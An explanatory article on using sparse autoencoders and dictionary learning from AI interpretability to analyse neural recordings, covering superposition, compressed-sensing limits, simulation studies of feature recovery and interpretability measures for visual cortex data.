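# Applying sparse dictionary learning from AI interpretability to neural recordings

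## Sparse dictionary learning and the brain recordings it is applied to

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for approximating each point in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few patterns. The methods learn the full set of patterns, called the dictionary, from the data. A photograph, for instance, might reduce to some edges at particular places, chosen from a large dictionary of possible edges. Vision researchers developed one form of the idea in the 1990s to explain how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. Around 2023, AI researchers began using it to interpret the internals of language models, mostly in the form of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns both the dictionary and a rule for choosing patterns from it. Researchers have since applied SAEs to several kinds of brain data: the electrical spikes of single neurons, optical recordings,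 scalp voltages and brain scans.

### From visual cortex to language models and back

The 1990s work set out to explain simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge in one small part of the visual field, at one orientation and within a limited range of scales. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether these preferences follow from the statistics of natural scenes. They described each small image patch as a weighted sum of patterns and adjusted the patterns to reduce a loss with two terms. One term was the squared error of the reconstructed patch. The other was a penalty that grew as activity spread over more of the weights, which favoured descriptions with few active patterns.

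The training images were 16-by-16-pixel patches cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 patterns had become small oriented edges. Their length averaged 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 in real simple cells, and they covered 1.1 octaves in spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5. Principal component analysis, the standard tool of the time, produces components that spread over the whole patch instead of small oriented edges. These components look the same even if the images are first scrambled in a way that destroys every edge.

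Olshausen and Field fitted the dictionary to photographs, not to neural recordings, and compared the result with published measurements of cells. The match is good evidence that an efficient sparse code for natural images would resemble V1, but weaker evidence that V1 computes such a code. They noted that several other algorithms built on similar principles could probably reach similar patterns. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than the data has effective dimensions. Most later uses of the method depend on such dictionaries.

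Meanwhile, signal processing engineers were working on overcomplete dictionaries for their own purposes, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability. Autoencoders with a sparsity constraint followed, and *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, cites early examples that learned edge-like patterns directly from images such as handwritten digits.

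A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and interpretability researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of its activity. A feature here is a property of the input or of some internal state that the network is thought to represent. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap and interfere with others. The interference does little harm if the features are rarely active together. If a network stores features this way, finding them is a sparse dictionary learning problem. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

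They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose main internal vector has 512 entries. To score a learned pattern, they had a second language model describe it from sample texts and then predict its activity on other texts. The SAE patterns scored higher on average than the model's own units, random directions, principal components and independent components. This advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 the SAE patterns scored about the same as independent components, and by the last layer the advantage had almost disappeared.

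Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) treat this as the same phenomenon as polysemanticity in AI models, and they test a single theory on model activations and on recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a high-level visual area. They also note that some neurons, such as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human temporal lobe, instead respond to one specific concept.

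Mixed selectivity does not by itself show superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two features, each represented by its own neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Undoing the rotation recovers them completely. A population with many mixed neurons may therefore need an overcomplete dictionary, or it may need only a better choice of axes.

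### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be a list of activity values at one moment, say the firing rates of all the neurons in a recording. Dictionary learning assumes that

x ≈ Dz + b

where the columns of the matrix D are the patterns, z holds one weight per pattern, and b is a constant baseline. The weights are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any given x. Only x is known at the start. The method has to find D, b and a separate z for every data point.

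Older algorithms search for the best z anew each time. An SAE instead learns an encoder that produces z in one pass, and a decoder that rebuilds x from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W and c are the encoder's weights and offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each entry of z is called a latent. A latent can help rebuild x without matching anything real in the network or the brain.

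Training needs some pressure towards sparsity, since an overcomplete dictionary could otherwise rebuild the data in endless ways. The common choice is the L1 penalty. The SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so that every unit of latent activity costs something, and the number λ sets the price. A direct penalty on the number of active latents would express the aim better, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The L1 penalty has two side effects. The network could evade it by making the latents tiny and the patterns huge, and for this reason researchers usually fix the length of each pattern. The penalty also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active, an effect known as shrinkage.

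The TopK rule replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. The encoder computes all its values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This makes sparsity exact and avoids shrinkage, and the researcher chooses k instead of λ. In language models, k is commonly between 32 and 150. However, the limit is the same for every data point, whether the animal is watching a blank screen or a busy film. A variant, Batch TopK, applies the limit across a batch of data points so that some can keep more values than others.

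An example with two neurons and three features shows both why sparsity helps and where it stops helping. It builds on one from Shi and colleagues. Suppose both neurons fire at 10 spikes per second at rest, and features A, B and C push the pair in three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature, at strength 4 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| A | 14 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 13.5 |
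| C | 8 | 6.5 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so both have mixed selectivity. If the recording reads (14, 10), it could come from A at strength 4, from A at 5 with B and C at 1 each, or from A at 6 with B and C at 2 each, because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. Two measurements are not enough to determine three unknowns, so the L1 penalty selects the explanation with the smallest total strength. The first explanation has a total of 4, and the others have totals of 7 and 10.

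An encoder that uses the same three directions gets this case right in one pass. It measures how far the activity, relative to baseline, points along each direction, which gives 4 for A, −2 for B and −2 for C. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only A, at 4.

If A and B are both active at strength 4, the same encoder finds the right features but returns each at 2, because their directions partly cancel. A slower algorithm that solved for the smallest non-negative weights with an exact fit would recover 4 and 4. The SAE therefore gives up some accuracy for speed, and Barez and colleagues note that classical dictionary learning can still produce the better dictionary in some cases. If all three features are active at equal strength, the neurons read (10, 10), the same as at rest, so no method can distinguish the two situations. The example also assumes that the encoder already has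 the correct dictionary. In a real study, researchers have to learn it from the data, and whether they can depends on how sparse the features are, how they overlap and how much noise there is.

### The decompositions neuroscientists already used

Neuroscientists used three standard decompositions long before SAEs, and these are the natural baselines. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data's variance each captures. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds components whose activities are as statistically independent as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds non-negative data by adding non-negative parts, which cannot cancel each other.

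In the two-neuron example, PCA and classical ICA cannot recover all three features. PCA can return at most two directions from two neurons. If the three features occur one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, the activity varies by the same amount in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. Classical ICA also stops at two components because it assumes as many sources as measurements. NMF can learn more parts than there are neurons, but its basic form does not favor using only a few of them at a time.

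These limits matter less if the brain area's features do not overlap, and the older methods have worked well on neural recordings. The paper introducing *CaNetiCs*, an open-source toolbox for calcium imaging data, describes PCA and ICA as widely used for finding coordinated activity. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for Analyzing State Dependent Neuronal Network Dynamics* (Carbonero, Noueihed and colleagues, 2024) applies NMF to calcium recordings, which suit the method because raw fluorescence is never negative. *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*, a 2024 review by Stringer and Pachitariu, recommends PCA or NMF as a simple way to reduce noise in single-neuron activity before further analysis. Finding interpretable latents in a recording with an SAE therefore shows little until someone has run these methods on the same data.

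### What the recordings measure

The entries of x mean quite different things in different kinds of recording.

| Method | What one value reflects | Values per moment | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrophysiology | Spikes of one neuron | Hundreds to thousands | Milliseconds |
| Two-photon calcium imaging | Calcium-linked fluorescence of one neuron | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | Usually a few to tens of images per second |
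| Fibre photometry | Pooled fluorescence near a fibre tip | One per fibre and sensor | Below a second |
| EEG | Voltage at one point on the scalp | Tens to a few hundred | Milliseconds |
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation in one voxel | Tens of thousands or more | An image every second or two |

In electrophysiology, fine electrodes inside the brain record the brief voltage pulses, or spikes, with which neurons signal. Software then assigns each spike to the neuron that probably produced it, with some errors. Electrodes reach deep areas easily, and no other method times single neurons so precisely. Variability in the neurons themselves is a larger problem than sorting errors. As Stringer and Pachitariu point out, a neuron's spike count varies across repeats of the same stimulus, so researchers often average over repeats, which leaves less time for new stimuli.

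Calcium imaging films neurons that carry a fluorescent protein, which brightens as calcium enters the cell during spiking. It has been used to record more neurons at once than any other method, though the largest recordings only reach that scale by using a lower time resolution. The fluorescence rises and fades more slowly than the spikes do, so analysts estimate the spike times from it.

Fibre photometry also measures fluorescence, but through a single optical fibre that collects light from all the tissue around its tip. Simpson, Akam and colleagues (2024), in *Lights, fiber, action! A primer on in vivo fiber photometry*, give the extent of that tissue as 50 to 400 micrometres. The sensor protein can report calcium or a chemical messenger such as dopamine, and researchers can restrict it to one type of cell. *Fiber photometry*, the guide to the GuPPy analysis package, describes the output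 as one fluorescence trace for the whole population. Because there is no population vector to unmix, an analyst can apply a dictionary only by cutting the trace into stretches of time and treating each stretch as a data point. The learned patterns are then shapes in time and don't show which neurons are active together. Simpson and colleagues also warn that the signal is neither linear nor an absolute measure, and that movement, blood flow, acidity and the gradual bleaching of the sensor all change it. Any of these could produce a recurring shape that a dictionary would learn.

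Electroencephalography (EEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) need no surgery and supply most of the human data. EEG electrodes on the scalp measure the summed voltage of large numbers of synchronized neurons. The skull blurs this signal, and blinks and muscle tension contaminate it. fMRI measures blood oxygen levels, which peak about five seconds after the neural activity that raises them. It divides the brain into voxels, usually two or three millimetres across, each of which pools the activity of large numbers of neurons.

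Because of this pooling, a voxel can respond to both faces and buildings even if it contains two separate groups of neurons, each perfectly selective. The mixing then comes from the scanner. Electrode recordings raise a related problem because they sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives a figure of about 150 million neurons for human V1, whereas a recording may include several hundred. Features can outnumber the recorded neurons even when the whole area has more neurons than features. An overcomplete dictionary that fits a recording well therefore doesn't prove that the brain uses superposition.

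### Why a language model is the easier subject

The same essay lists the advantages that an interpretability researcher has over a neuroscientist. The researcher can record every unit of an artificial network, without noise, for any number of inputs. The units stay the same from day to day, and any other laboratory with a copy of the network can examine them too. The researcher can also read every connection strength and switch off a unit with a line of code. In a brain, by contrast, the electrodes eventually come out, the neurons drift, and no two animals share a neuron.

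Language models provide far more data than brain recordings do. Cunningham and colleagues fitted some of their dictionaries to about 7 million activation vectors from a model with 70 million or 410 million parameters, a small job by the field's standards. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). An hour of fMRI at one scan every two seconds gives 1,800 vectors, and consecutive vectors are nearly identical because the blood response is slow. Even the largest picture-viewing studies show one person only about ten thousand different pictures.

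Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, ten of them active per image, all used equally often. With ten thousand images, each latent has about 100 examples to learn from. With 7 million vectors, it would have 70,000. Having too few examples most affects rare features, which an overcomplete dictionary is supposed to find.

Unlike a language model processing a fixed text, a brain also produces activity unrelated to the experiment. In mouse visual cortex, according to Stringer and Pachitariu, spontaneous activity follows the movements of the face, and its patterns are almost entirely different from those that stimuli evoke. Movements influence activity across the whole mouse brain, even during tasks meant to study something else. A latent that seems to track a decision may therefore be tracking a twitch of the whiskers, and an analyst could not tell without video of the animal.

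Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a conclusion from this contrast in a keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot understand language models, they probably cannot understand brains either. The inference is reasonable, but failure on brains does not imply failure on language models. An SAE may fail on a recording because of noise, pooling or a shortage of data, none of which is a problem with an AI model.

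### Recordings, models of recordings, and models beside recordings

Studies that apply SAEs "to the brain" differ above all in what they feed into the SAE.

The most direct approach is to decompose the recording itself. In this case, x contains firing rates, fluorescence values or voxel responses, and each column of the dictionary is a pattern across neurons, across voxels or, for a single trace, across time. The dictionary depends on the stimuli as well as the brain activity. For example, if every picture of a dog in the experiment also contains grass, no analysis of the responses can separate a latent for dogs from a latent for grass.

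Researchers can instead decompose a model trained on recordings. Some laboratories now train large networks on data from many sessions or many people and reuse them for several tasks, like the foundation models behind chatbots. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), for example, applies a TopK SAE to the internal vectors of POYO+, a transformer trained on neural data. The SAE has more latents than the vectors have entries, and the original vectors are kept for comparison. This approach avoids some of the problems with raw data, since the network can combine sessions that recorded different neurons and can smooth over part of the noise. But the latents then describe the network's representation of the recording. A network trained to predict an animal's running speed is likely to represent running speed clearly, whether or not any group of neurons in the brain does.

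In the remaining approach, the SAE is trained only on an AI model's activations. A volunteer in a scanner looks at photographs or listens to a story, and the AI model processes the same material. The researchers decompose the model's activations with the SAE, then fit an encoding model that predicts the response of each voxel or neuron from the latents. The brain data affect only the encoding model's weights, so the dictionary would be the same if the recordings came from another person or a monkey. A good prediction shows that the latents carry information that also shapes the brain's response. It does not show that the brain divides up that information in the same way, since another dictionary for the same AI model, or the model's raw units, might predict the responses just as well.

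## Recovering known features from simulated recordings

Nobody knows the true features behind a real recording, so researchers have only indirect ways to judge the latents a sparse autoencoder learns from it. In a simulation, they choose the ground-truth features themselves, mix them into artificial neural activity, and check whether the autoencoder recovers them.

An SAE returns its latents in no particular order and at no particular scale, so researchers first pair each true feature with a latent. They can then score recovery by the cosine similarity between the feature's pattern and the latent's, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They can also use the average correlation, across data points, between each feature's strength and its paired latent's. Neither score depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the data, and several simulations have found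 excellent reconstruction alongside very poor recovery.

### NLDisco

Dictionary learning was used on spike trains before it was used on language models. Tezuka (2015), in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning for spike trains to find spatio-temporal patterns*, proposed it because an observed spike train may be several superimposed patterns. NLDisco (Neural Latent Discovery) applies the newer methods from AI interpretability to neural recordings. Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina presented it in 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They developed it because many existing models of neural populations predict behaviour well but have internal variables that are hard to interpret.

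The core of the pipeline is a sparse encoder-decoder model, such as an SAE. To apply one to spikes, an analyst counts each neuron's spikes in short time bins. The counts in each bin form one activity vector, which an SAE reconstructs. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts SAEs in one framework with transcoders, which instead predict a network component's output from its input. A transcoder for neural recordings might predict one brain area's activity from another's.

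The analyst uses behavioural data only after training, lining up each latent's activity with whatever the experiment logged in the same time bins, such as the animal's position, its speed or the picture on the screen. The aim, according to Data on the Brain and Mind's *NLDisco* tutorial, is to find latents that correspond to specific behavioural or environmental variables. A latent that is active only in one corner of a maze would be only a candidate for a place feature, because the animal may also slow down or expect food there.

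The abstract *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* reports that NLDisco recovered the ground-truth features of a synthetic dataset. It gives no recovery score and mentions no competing method or real recording. The result is evidence that the software works on a problem its developers set. The harder that problem was, the more the result means. Its difficulty depends on how many features there were, how many were active together, how many neurons carried them and how noisy those neurons were.

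### When recovery is possible at all

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of when features can be recovered. The theory has three steps: a network represents features up to linear mixing, sparse coding undoes the mixing, and a measure of interpretability is used to check the result. The journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps these steps.

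The first step starts from hidden variables z, which might record that a scene contains an elephant or that a ball is pink. The world turns z into an image, and a network turns the image into activity y. Both transformations are highly nonlinear, yet for networks trained to classify images, a theorem shows that at the best possible solution they combine into a linear one:

y = Φz

Each column of the matrix Φ is the activity pattern of one feature. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision model. They added the model's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activity for a picture of both. The effect was statistically significant over ten such examples, but adding the raw pixels showed no such effect.

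Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes the network has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, whereas in superposition it has fewer. Zhou and Klindt have since filled part of this gap. They count the independent combinations of the hidden variables that the labels depend on, and prove that if the network has at least that many dimensions, the classification-relevant part of its activity is linear in the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear, so a linear dictionary is the wrong model. They also consider the case where the two numbers are equal, activity cannot be negative, and high activity is penalized. Under some further assumptions about the data, they prove that each unit then encodes a single variable, which leaves an SAE nothing to separate.

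All these proofs concern networks that have reached the lowest possible classification error. The claim that features mix linearly in the brain depends on the assumption that a cortical area resembles such a network.

The second step relies on compressed sensing, a body of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. Suppose there are n possible features, of which at most k are active at once, and m measurements, here the recorded neurons. Recovery succeeds with high probability if

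m > C · k ln(n/k)

where C is a constant that depends on, among other things, how the patterns overlap. For 2,000 features with 10 active, n/k is 200, its natural logarithm is about 5.3, and the requirement is about 53 neurons before the constant. If C were 2, it would be 106. The logarithm reflects the number of possible answers: there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 10 features out of 2,000, and the measurements have to single out one of them.

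| Possible features (n) | Active at once (k) | k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 53 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 76 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 184 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 461 |

Increasing the number of possible features tenfold raises the number of neurons required by only 23, whereas increasing the number of active features fivefold raises it by 131. A very large dictionary is therefore feasible if the brain uses few of its features at a time.

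Recovery also requires that no two sparse combinations produce the same activity. In the earlier example with two neurons and three features, A and B together at strength 4 give the same reading as C at strength −4. The example avoids this ambiguity only because the latents cannot be negative.

The third step is needed because nobody can compare the recovered features with the true ones in a real network. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier for people to interpret than a mixture, so that higher interpretability indicates better recovery. One measure of interpretability is the word intrusion task, in which people look for the odd word out in a list that otherwise reflects one latent. They cite a 2012 study of word vectors in which people's precision on this kind of task was 46% for a standard decomposition and 92% for a sparse, non-negative one. The more interpretable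 decomposition predicted fMRI signals only about as well as the other. Interpretability measures also depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd word out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

Zhou and Klindt tried a test that can be run without knowing the true features. If interpretable units reflect real features of the world, they should have close counterparts in other systems trained on similar data. This prediction held for all twelve directed comparisons among four vision models. Between two macaques, with 58 and 110 recorded neurons, the correlations between interpretability and having a counterpart were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

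### What a recording adds to the requirement

The figure of 53 neurons assumes noiseless measurements, patterns spread across the recorded neurons, and a known dictionary. Recordings meet none of these conditions.

Because spike counts are noisy, a recording may need many neurons to match one ideal measurement. If a feature raises a neuron's rate from 10 to 14 spikes per second, the expected count over 250 milliseconds rises from 2.5 to 3.5. Under the usual simple model, a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean, so the count has a standard deviation of about 1.6 even without the feature. The feature is therefore hard to detect from one neuron. Sixteen similar neurons with independent noise would give an expected total of 56 instead of 40, with a standard deviation of about 6, and that difference is usually large enough to notice. Noise that the neurons share doesn't average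 out in this way. Activity related to movement or arousal also acts like extra active features, so it raises k, which of the two numbers has the larger effect on how many measurements are needed.

Unrecorded neurons matter because m counts only the neurons in the recording. If every feature involves most of an area's neurons, a sample of a hundred or so may be enough. But if a feature involves only 1% of them, a random sample of 110 neurons has a one-in-three chance of including none of its neurons, and then no algorithm can recover the feature from the recording.

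The most serious problem is that the dictionary is unknown. Compressed sensing assumes Φ is known, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for neural data, and dictionary learning has to estimate it from the same recording. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) points out that the general problem has no unique solution without further assumptions. Most methods add the assumption that features combine linearly. Zhou and Klindt measured how much not knowing the dictionary harms recovery in simulations that met the theory's conditions. A supervised sparse method recovered the features almost perfectly at every level of sparsity they tried. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with only one feature active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active.

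*Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) gives an idea of how much data one session supplies. It uses a recording of 110 neurons over about 1,100 trials, so few that the researchers mixed trials at random to create more. The recording contains about 121,000 numbers, while a dictionary of 2,000 patterns across 110 neurons has 220,000 entries to estimate. With ten features active per trial, each would appear in only five or six trials on average. The session has far too little data for learning the dictionary, even though it passes the compressed-sensing test with a constant of 2. The researchers were looking only for the geometry of orientation, which needs far fewer than 2,000 features, so their data may well have been enough for that.

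### Where trained autoencoders fall short

Even when the data are sufficient in principle, training may not find the features. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early report, found that its SAEs recovered the true features, despite an initial suspicion that they might rebuild the data well while learning the wrong ones. Later work has found both outcomes.

Some features cannot be recovered correctly because of how they are mixed. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) solved a simplified SAE exactly, for features whose patterns interfere in a regular geometric way. The SAE has no baseline term or sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder share their weights. In one example, the first feature has its own dimension, and the second and third act in opposite directions along another. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and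 0.8, the activity is 0.5 in one dimension and 0.2 in the other. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activity perfectly, but shrinks the second feature to a fifth of its true strength and misses the third. A better algorithm would not help, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce exactly the same activity as 0.2 and 0.

Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. In simulations with 20-dimensional activity and 200 latents, each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. They propose giving high-variance dimensions more weight in the reconstruction error, because they take high variance as a sign that a dimension carries few features. This weighting improved recovery when many features were active. Spike counts would undermine that interpretation of variance,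 since a neuron's variance also rises with its firing rate, and the weighting might simply favour neurons that fire often.

Other failures come from the SAE's one-pass encoder. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that it cannot achieve the best possible recovery. Encoders with an extra layer do better. These results don't establish how large the shortfall is in practice, but in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found one case where it is very large.

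Plascencia placed 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. Ignoring its constant factor, the formula k ln(n/k) requires about 28 dimensions, less than half the number available. The data had no noise, and each setting had 262,144 training examples, enough for an ordinary feature to appear about 8,000 times. A fit counted as a recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 fits across ten settings met this criterion. Across those fits, 0.42% of features had a match that close, although the reconstruction was nearly perfect.

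The SAEs' description of the data was much denser than the true one. At the penalty that gave the best alignment among SAEs with 256 latents, about 115 latents were active at a time, counting even very weak activity, compared with about six true features. Doubling the training did not help. Doubling the latents to 512, at a different penalty, raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia then ran 3,300 more fits with the training procedure that most researchers use. Again none recovered the dictionary, although a third had too few latents to do so. The experiments used one fixed set of true patterns and only the basic SAE with an L1 penalty, so they don't rule out success with other designs.

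*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports mixed results for the TopK rule, which fixes the number of active latents. Its simulation had n = 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with k = 20 active, and the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In one setting, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the true patterns. Batch TopK and two other recent designs recovered almost none, although they explained 67% to 73% of the variance. The problem was hard because k ln(n/k) is about 102, so 100 dimensions fall slightly short even with a constant of 1. TopK could still succeed because the test scored recovery of the patterns, whereas the formula concerns recovery of each feature's strength at each data point.

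These simulations all combine features directly into the activity. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) uses a longer causal chain. Schuster simulated counts of gene activity in single cells, which, like spike counts, are whole numbers with many zeros. Core biological programs influenced a second layer of hidden variables, which influenced a third, which produced the counts. Schuster first trained an ordinary autoencoder on the counts and then trained SAEs on its internal vectors.

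The SAEs recovered the counts and the nearest layer of hidden variables almost perfectly, but no individual latent corresponded to the original programs at the top of the chain. PCA, ICA and singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, identified the variables about as well, with no significant advantage for the SAEs. Spikes also come at the end of a long chain, which runs from the world through the senses and several brain areas. Experimenters are usually interested in something further up that chain, but if the result carries over, an SAE would tend to find whatever drives the recorded neurons most directly, such as a shared input, along with latents that copy single neurons.

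### How close the simulations come to spike data

Most of these simulations imitate language models, and spike data differ from the simulated data in ways that mostly make recovery harder. The basic SAE failed on Plascencia's data even though the data were noiseless and plentiful and active features always had strengths between 1 and 2. Spiking noise would not make recovery easier. The successes are harder to extend to neural recordings than this failure is, because they depend on conditions that recordings rarely meet.

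The loss function is one difference that researchers can correct. Squared error penalizes a two-spike miss equally in a neuron that averages one spike per bin and in one that averages forty, although such a miss is routine in the busier neuron. Training therefore concentrates on neurons with high firing rates. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of recordings from many brain areas, trains its ordinary autoencoder with a Poisson loss, which measures each error relative to the variability expected at that firing rate. A sparse model could use the same loss.

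*Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* simulates recordings from a small number of hidden variables that change over time. An exponential function converts these variables into firing rates, and a Poisson process generates spikes from the rates. The exponential breaks the linear dictionary's assumption that features add. If two features each raise a neuron's rate from 10 to 20 spikes per second, a linear dictionary predicts 30 when both are active, but the exponential model gives 40. An SAE fitted to such data might need a third latent for the combination, even though the simulation contains no third feature. Neighbouring time bins are also similar, as consecutive fMRI scans are, so the data contain fewer independent examples.

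The models differ most in dimensionality. Simulations from AI interpretability have several times more features than units, while the neuroscience model has far fewer hidden variables than neurons, because the activity of hundreds or thousands of recorded neurons often stays close to a much smaller space. If 1,000 neurons vary along only 20 directions, they provide 20 distinct measurements, and the other 980 neurons only help average out noise. Twenty measurements are well below the 53 needed for 2,000 features with ten active. Low dimensionality may reflect a simple task that uses few features, in which case PCA followed by a good choice of axes might be enough. It may also mean that many features are squeezed into a small space, in which case the compressed-sensing limit applies.

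A more realistic test would add artificial features to a real session. The analyst would choose a few patterns across the recorded neurons, add spikes in those patterns at known times, and see how strong and frequent a pattern must be before the SAE finds it. The test would then have the same noise, correlations and amount of data as the actual experiment.

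## Interpretable directions in macaque and human visual cortex

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of superposition on brain data. Klindt and colleagues used interpretability as a sign that a direction in neural activity corresponds to a feature. If a brain area stores features as overlapping directions, some combinations of neurons should be easier to interpret than the individual neurons. They found such combinations in an image-recognition network, two sets of macaque recordings and human fMRI, and concluded that the brain might use superposition. For the brain data they used K-means clustering instead of an SAE, which limits what the result can show.

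### Scoring a direction without human judges

A direction here is a list of weights, one per neuron. An image's score along a direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' responses to that image. A single neuron corresponds to the direction that gives it a weight of 1 and all other neurons a weight of 0. Klindt and colleagues define a direction's interpretability index as the average similarity between its five highest-scoring images.

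They measure similarity in three ways. The simplest compares the average colour of two images. The second, LPIPS, compares the activity that the images produce inside a trained vision network, and roughly tracks whether the images look alike to people. The third is 1 if the images have the same category label and 0 otherwise. Under this third measure, a direction whose top five images were all cats would have an index of 1. If they were three cats and two cars, the index would be 0.4, because four of the ten pairs match.

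The index, like the later theory by Klindt and colleagues, is based on the idea that interpretability is a sign of a true feature. The 2023 study checked the index against human judgment using data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected more than 130,000 responses to a guessing game. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit of a vision network and nine that barely activate it, then guesses which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. People guess correctly more often when the unit is easier to understand.

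Klindt and colleagues automated the game. Their program compares each new image with the nine strongly activating ones, finds its closest match, and picks the new image whose match is better. They compared the program's choices with people's for units from four layers of ResNet50, a standard vision network. Agreement reached an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only in the earlier layers. They called this a good first proxy and restricted their other network analyses to an early layer.

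The proxy is less well supported for the brain recordings. Both macaque datasets come from the inferotemporal cortex, which is late in the visual pathway. Human participants judged only single units of artificial networks, not neurons, voxels or clusters from a brain.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) improved the automated game in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by using a newer similarity measure and also comparing each new image with the weakly activating ones. Their score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also predicted which untested units 236 new participants would find easy or hard. Automating the game therefore works well for artificial networks, but the brain results used the earlier version.

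In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) identified a flaw in the game. If the images that activate a unit most are all fish and those that activate it least are all dogs, a participant can answer by category without noticing what the unit responds to. They reduced the problem by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, though their inspection of the trials suggested that this only partly worked. The same shortcut exists in any recording that mixes faces with other objects, since for a face-preferring neuron one of the two new images will usually be a face and the other an object.

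### Clusters, units and a sparse autoencoder in an artificial network

K-means sorts the images into K groups so that images in the same group evoke similar responses across the whole population. Each group's average response, or centroid, serves as a direction. K-means can be seen as an extreme form of dictionary learning in which each image activates exactly one latent.

Klindt and colleagues first applied it to a layer of 256 units in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The K-means centroids had a higher index than the single units, the directions from PCA, ICA and NMF, and those from the SAE in the early report on taking features out of superposition. Klindt and colleagues trained that SAE on 50,000 activation vectors, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. Its best average index was −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for K-means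 (the units are arbitrary, and higher is better). The SAE's directions still scored higher than the network's units.

This ranking may reflect the index more than the methods. The index gives high scores to directions whose top images resemble each other in every respect. K-means groups images with similar overall responses, whereas an SAE is designed to describe each image as a sum of parts. If an SAE found a pure latent for "red", its top images might be a bus, an apple and a coat, which would score poorly even though the latent was correct.

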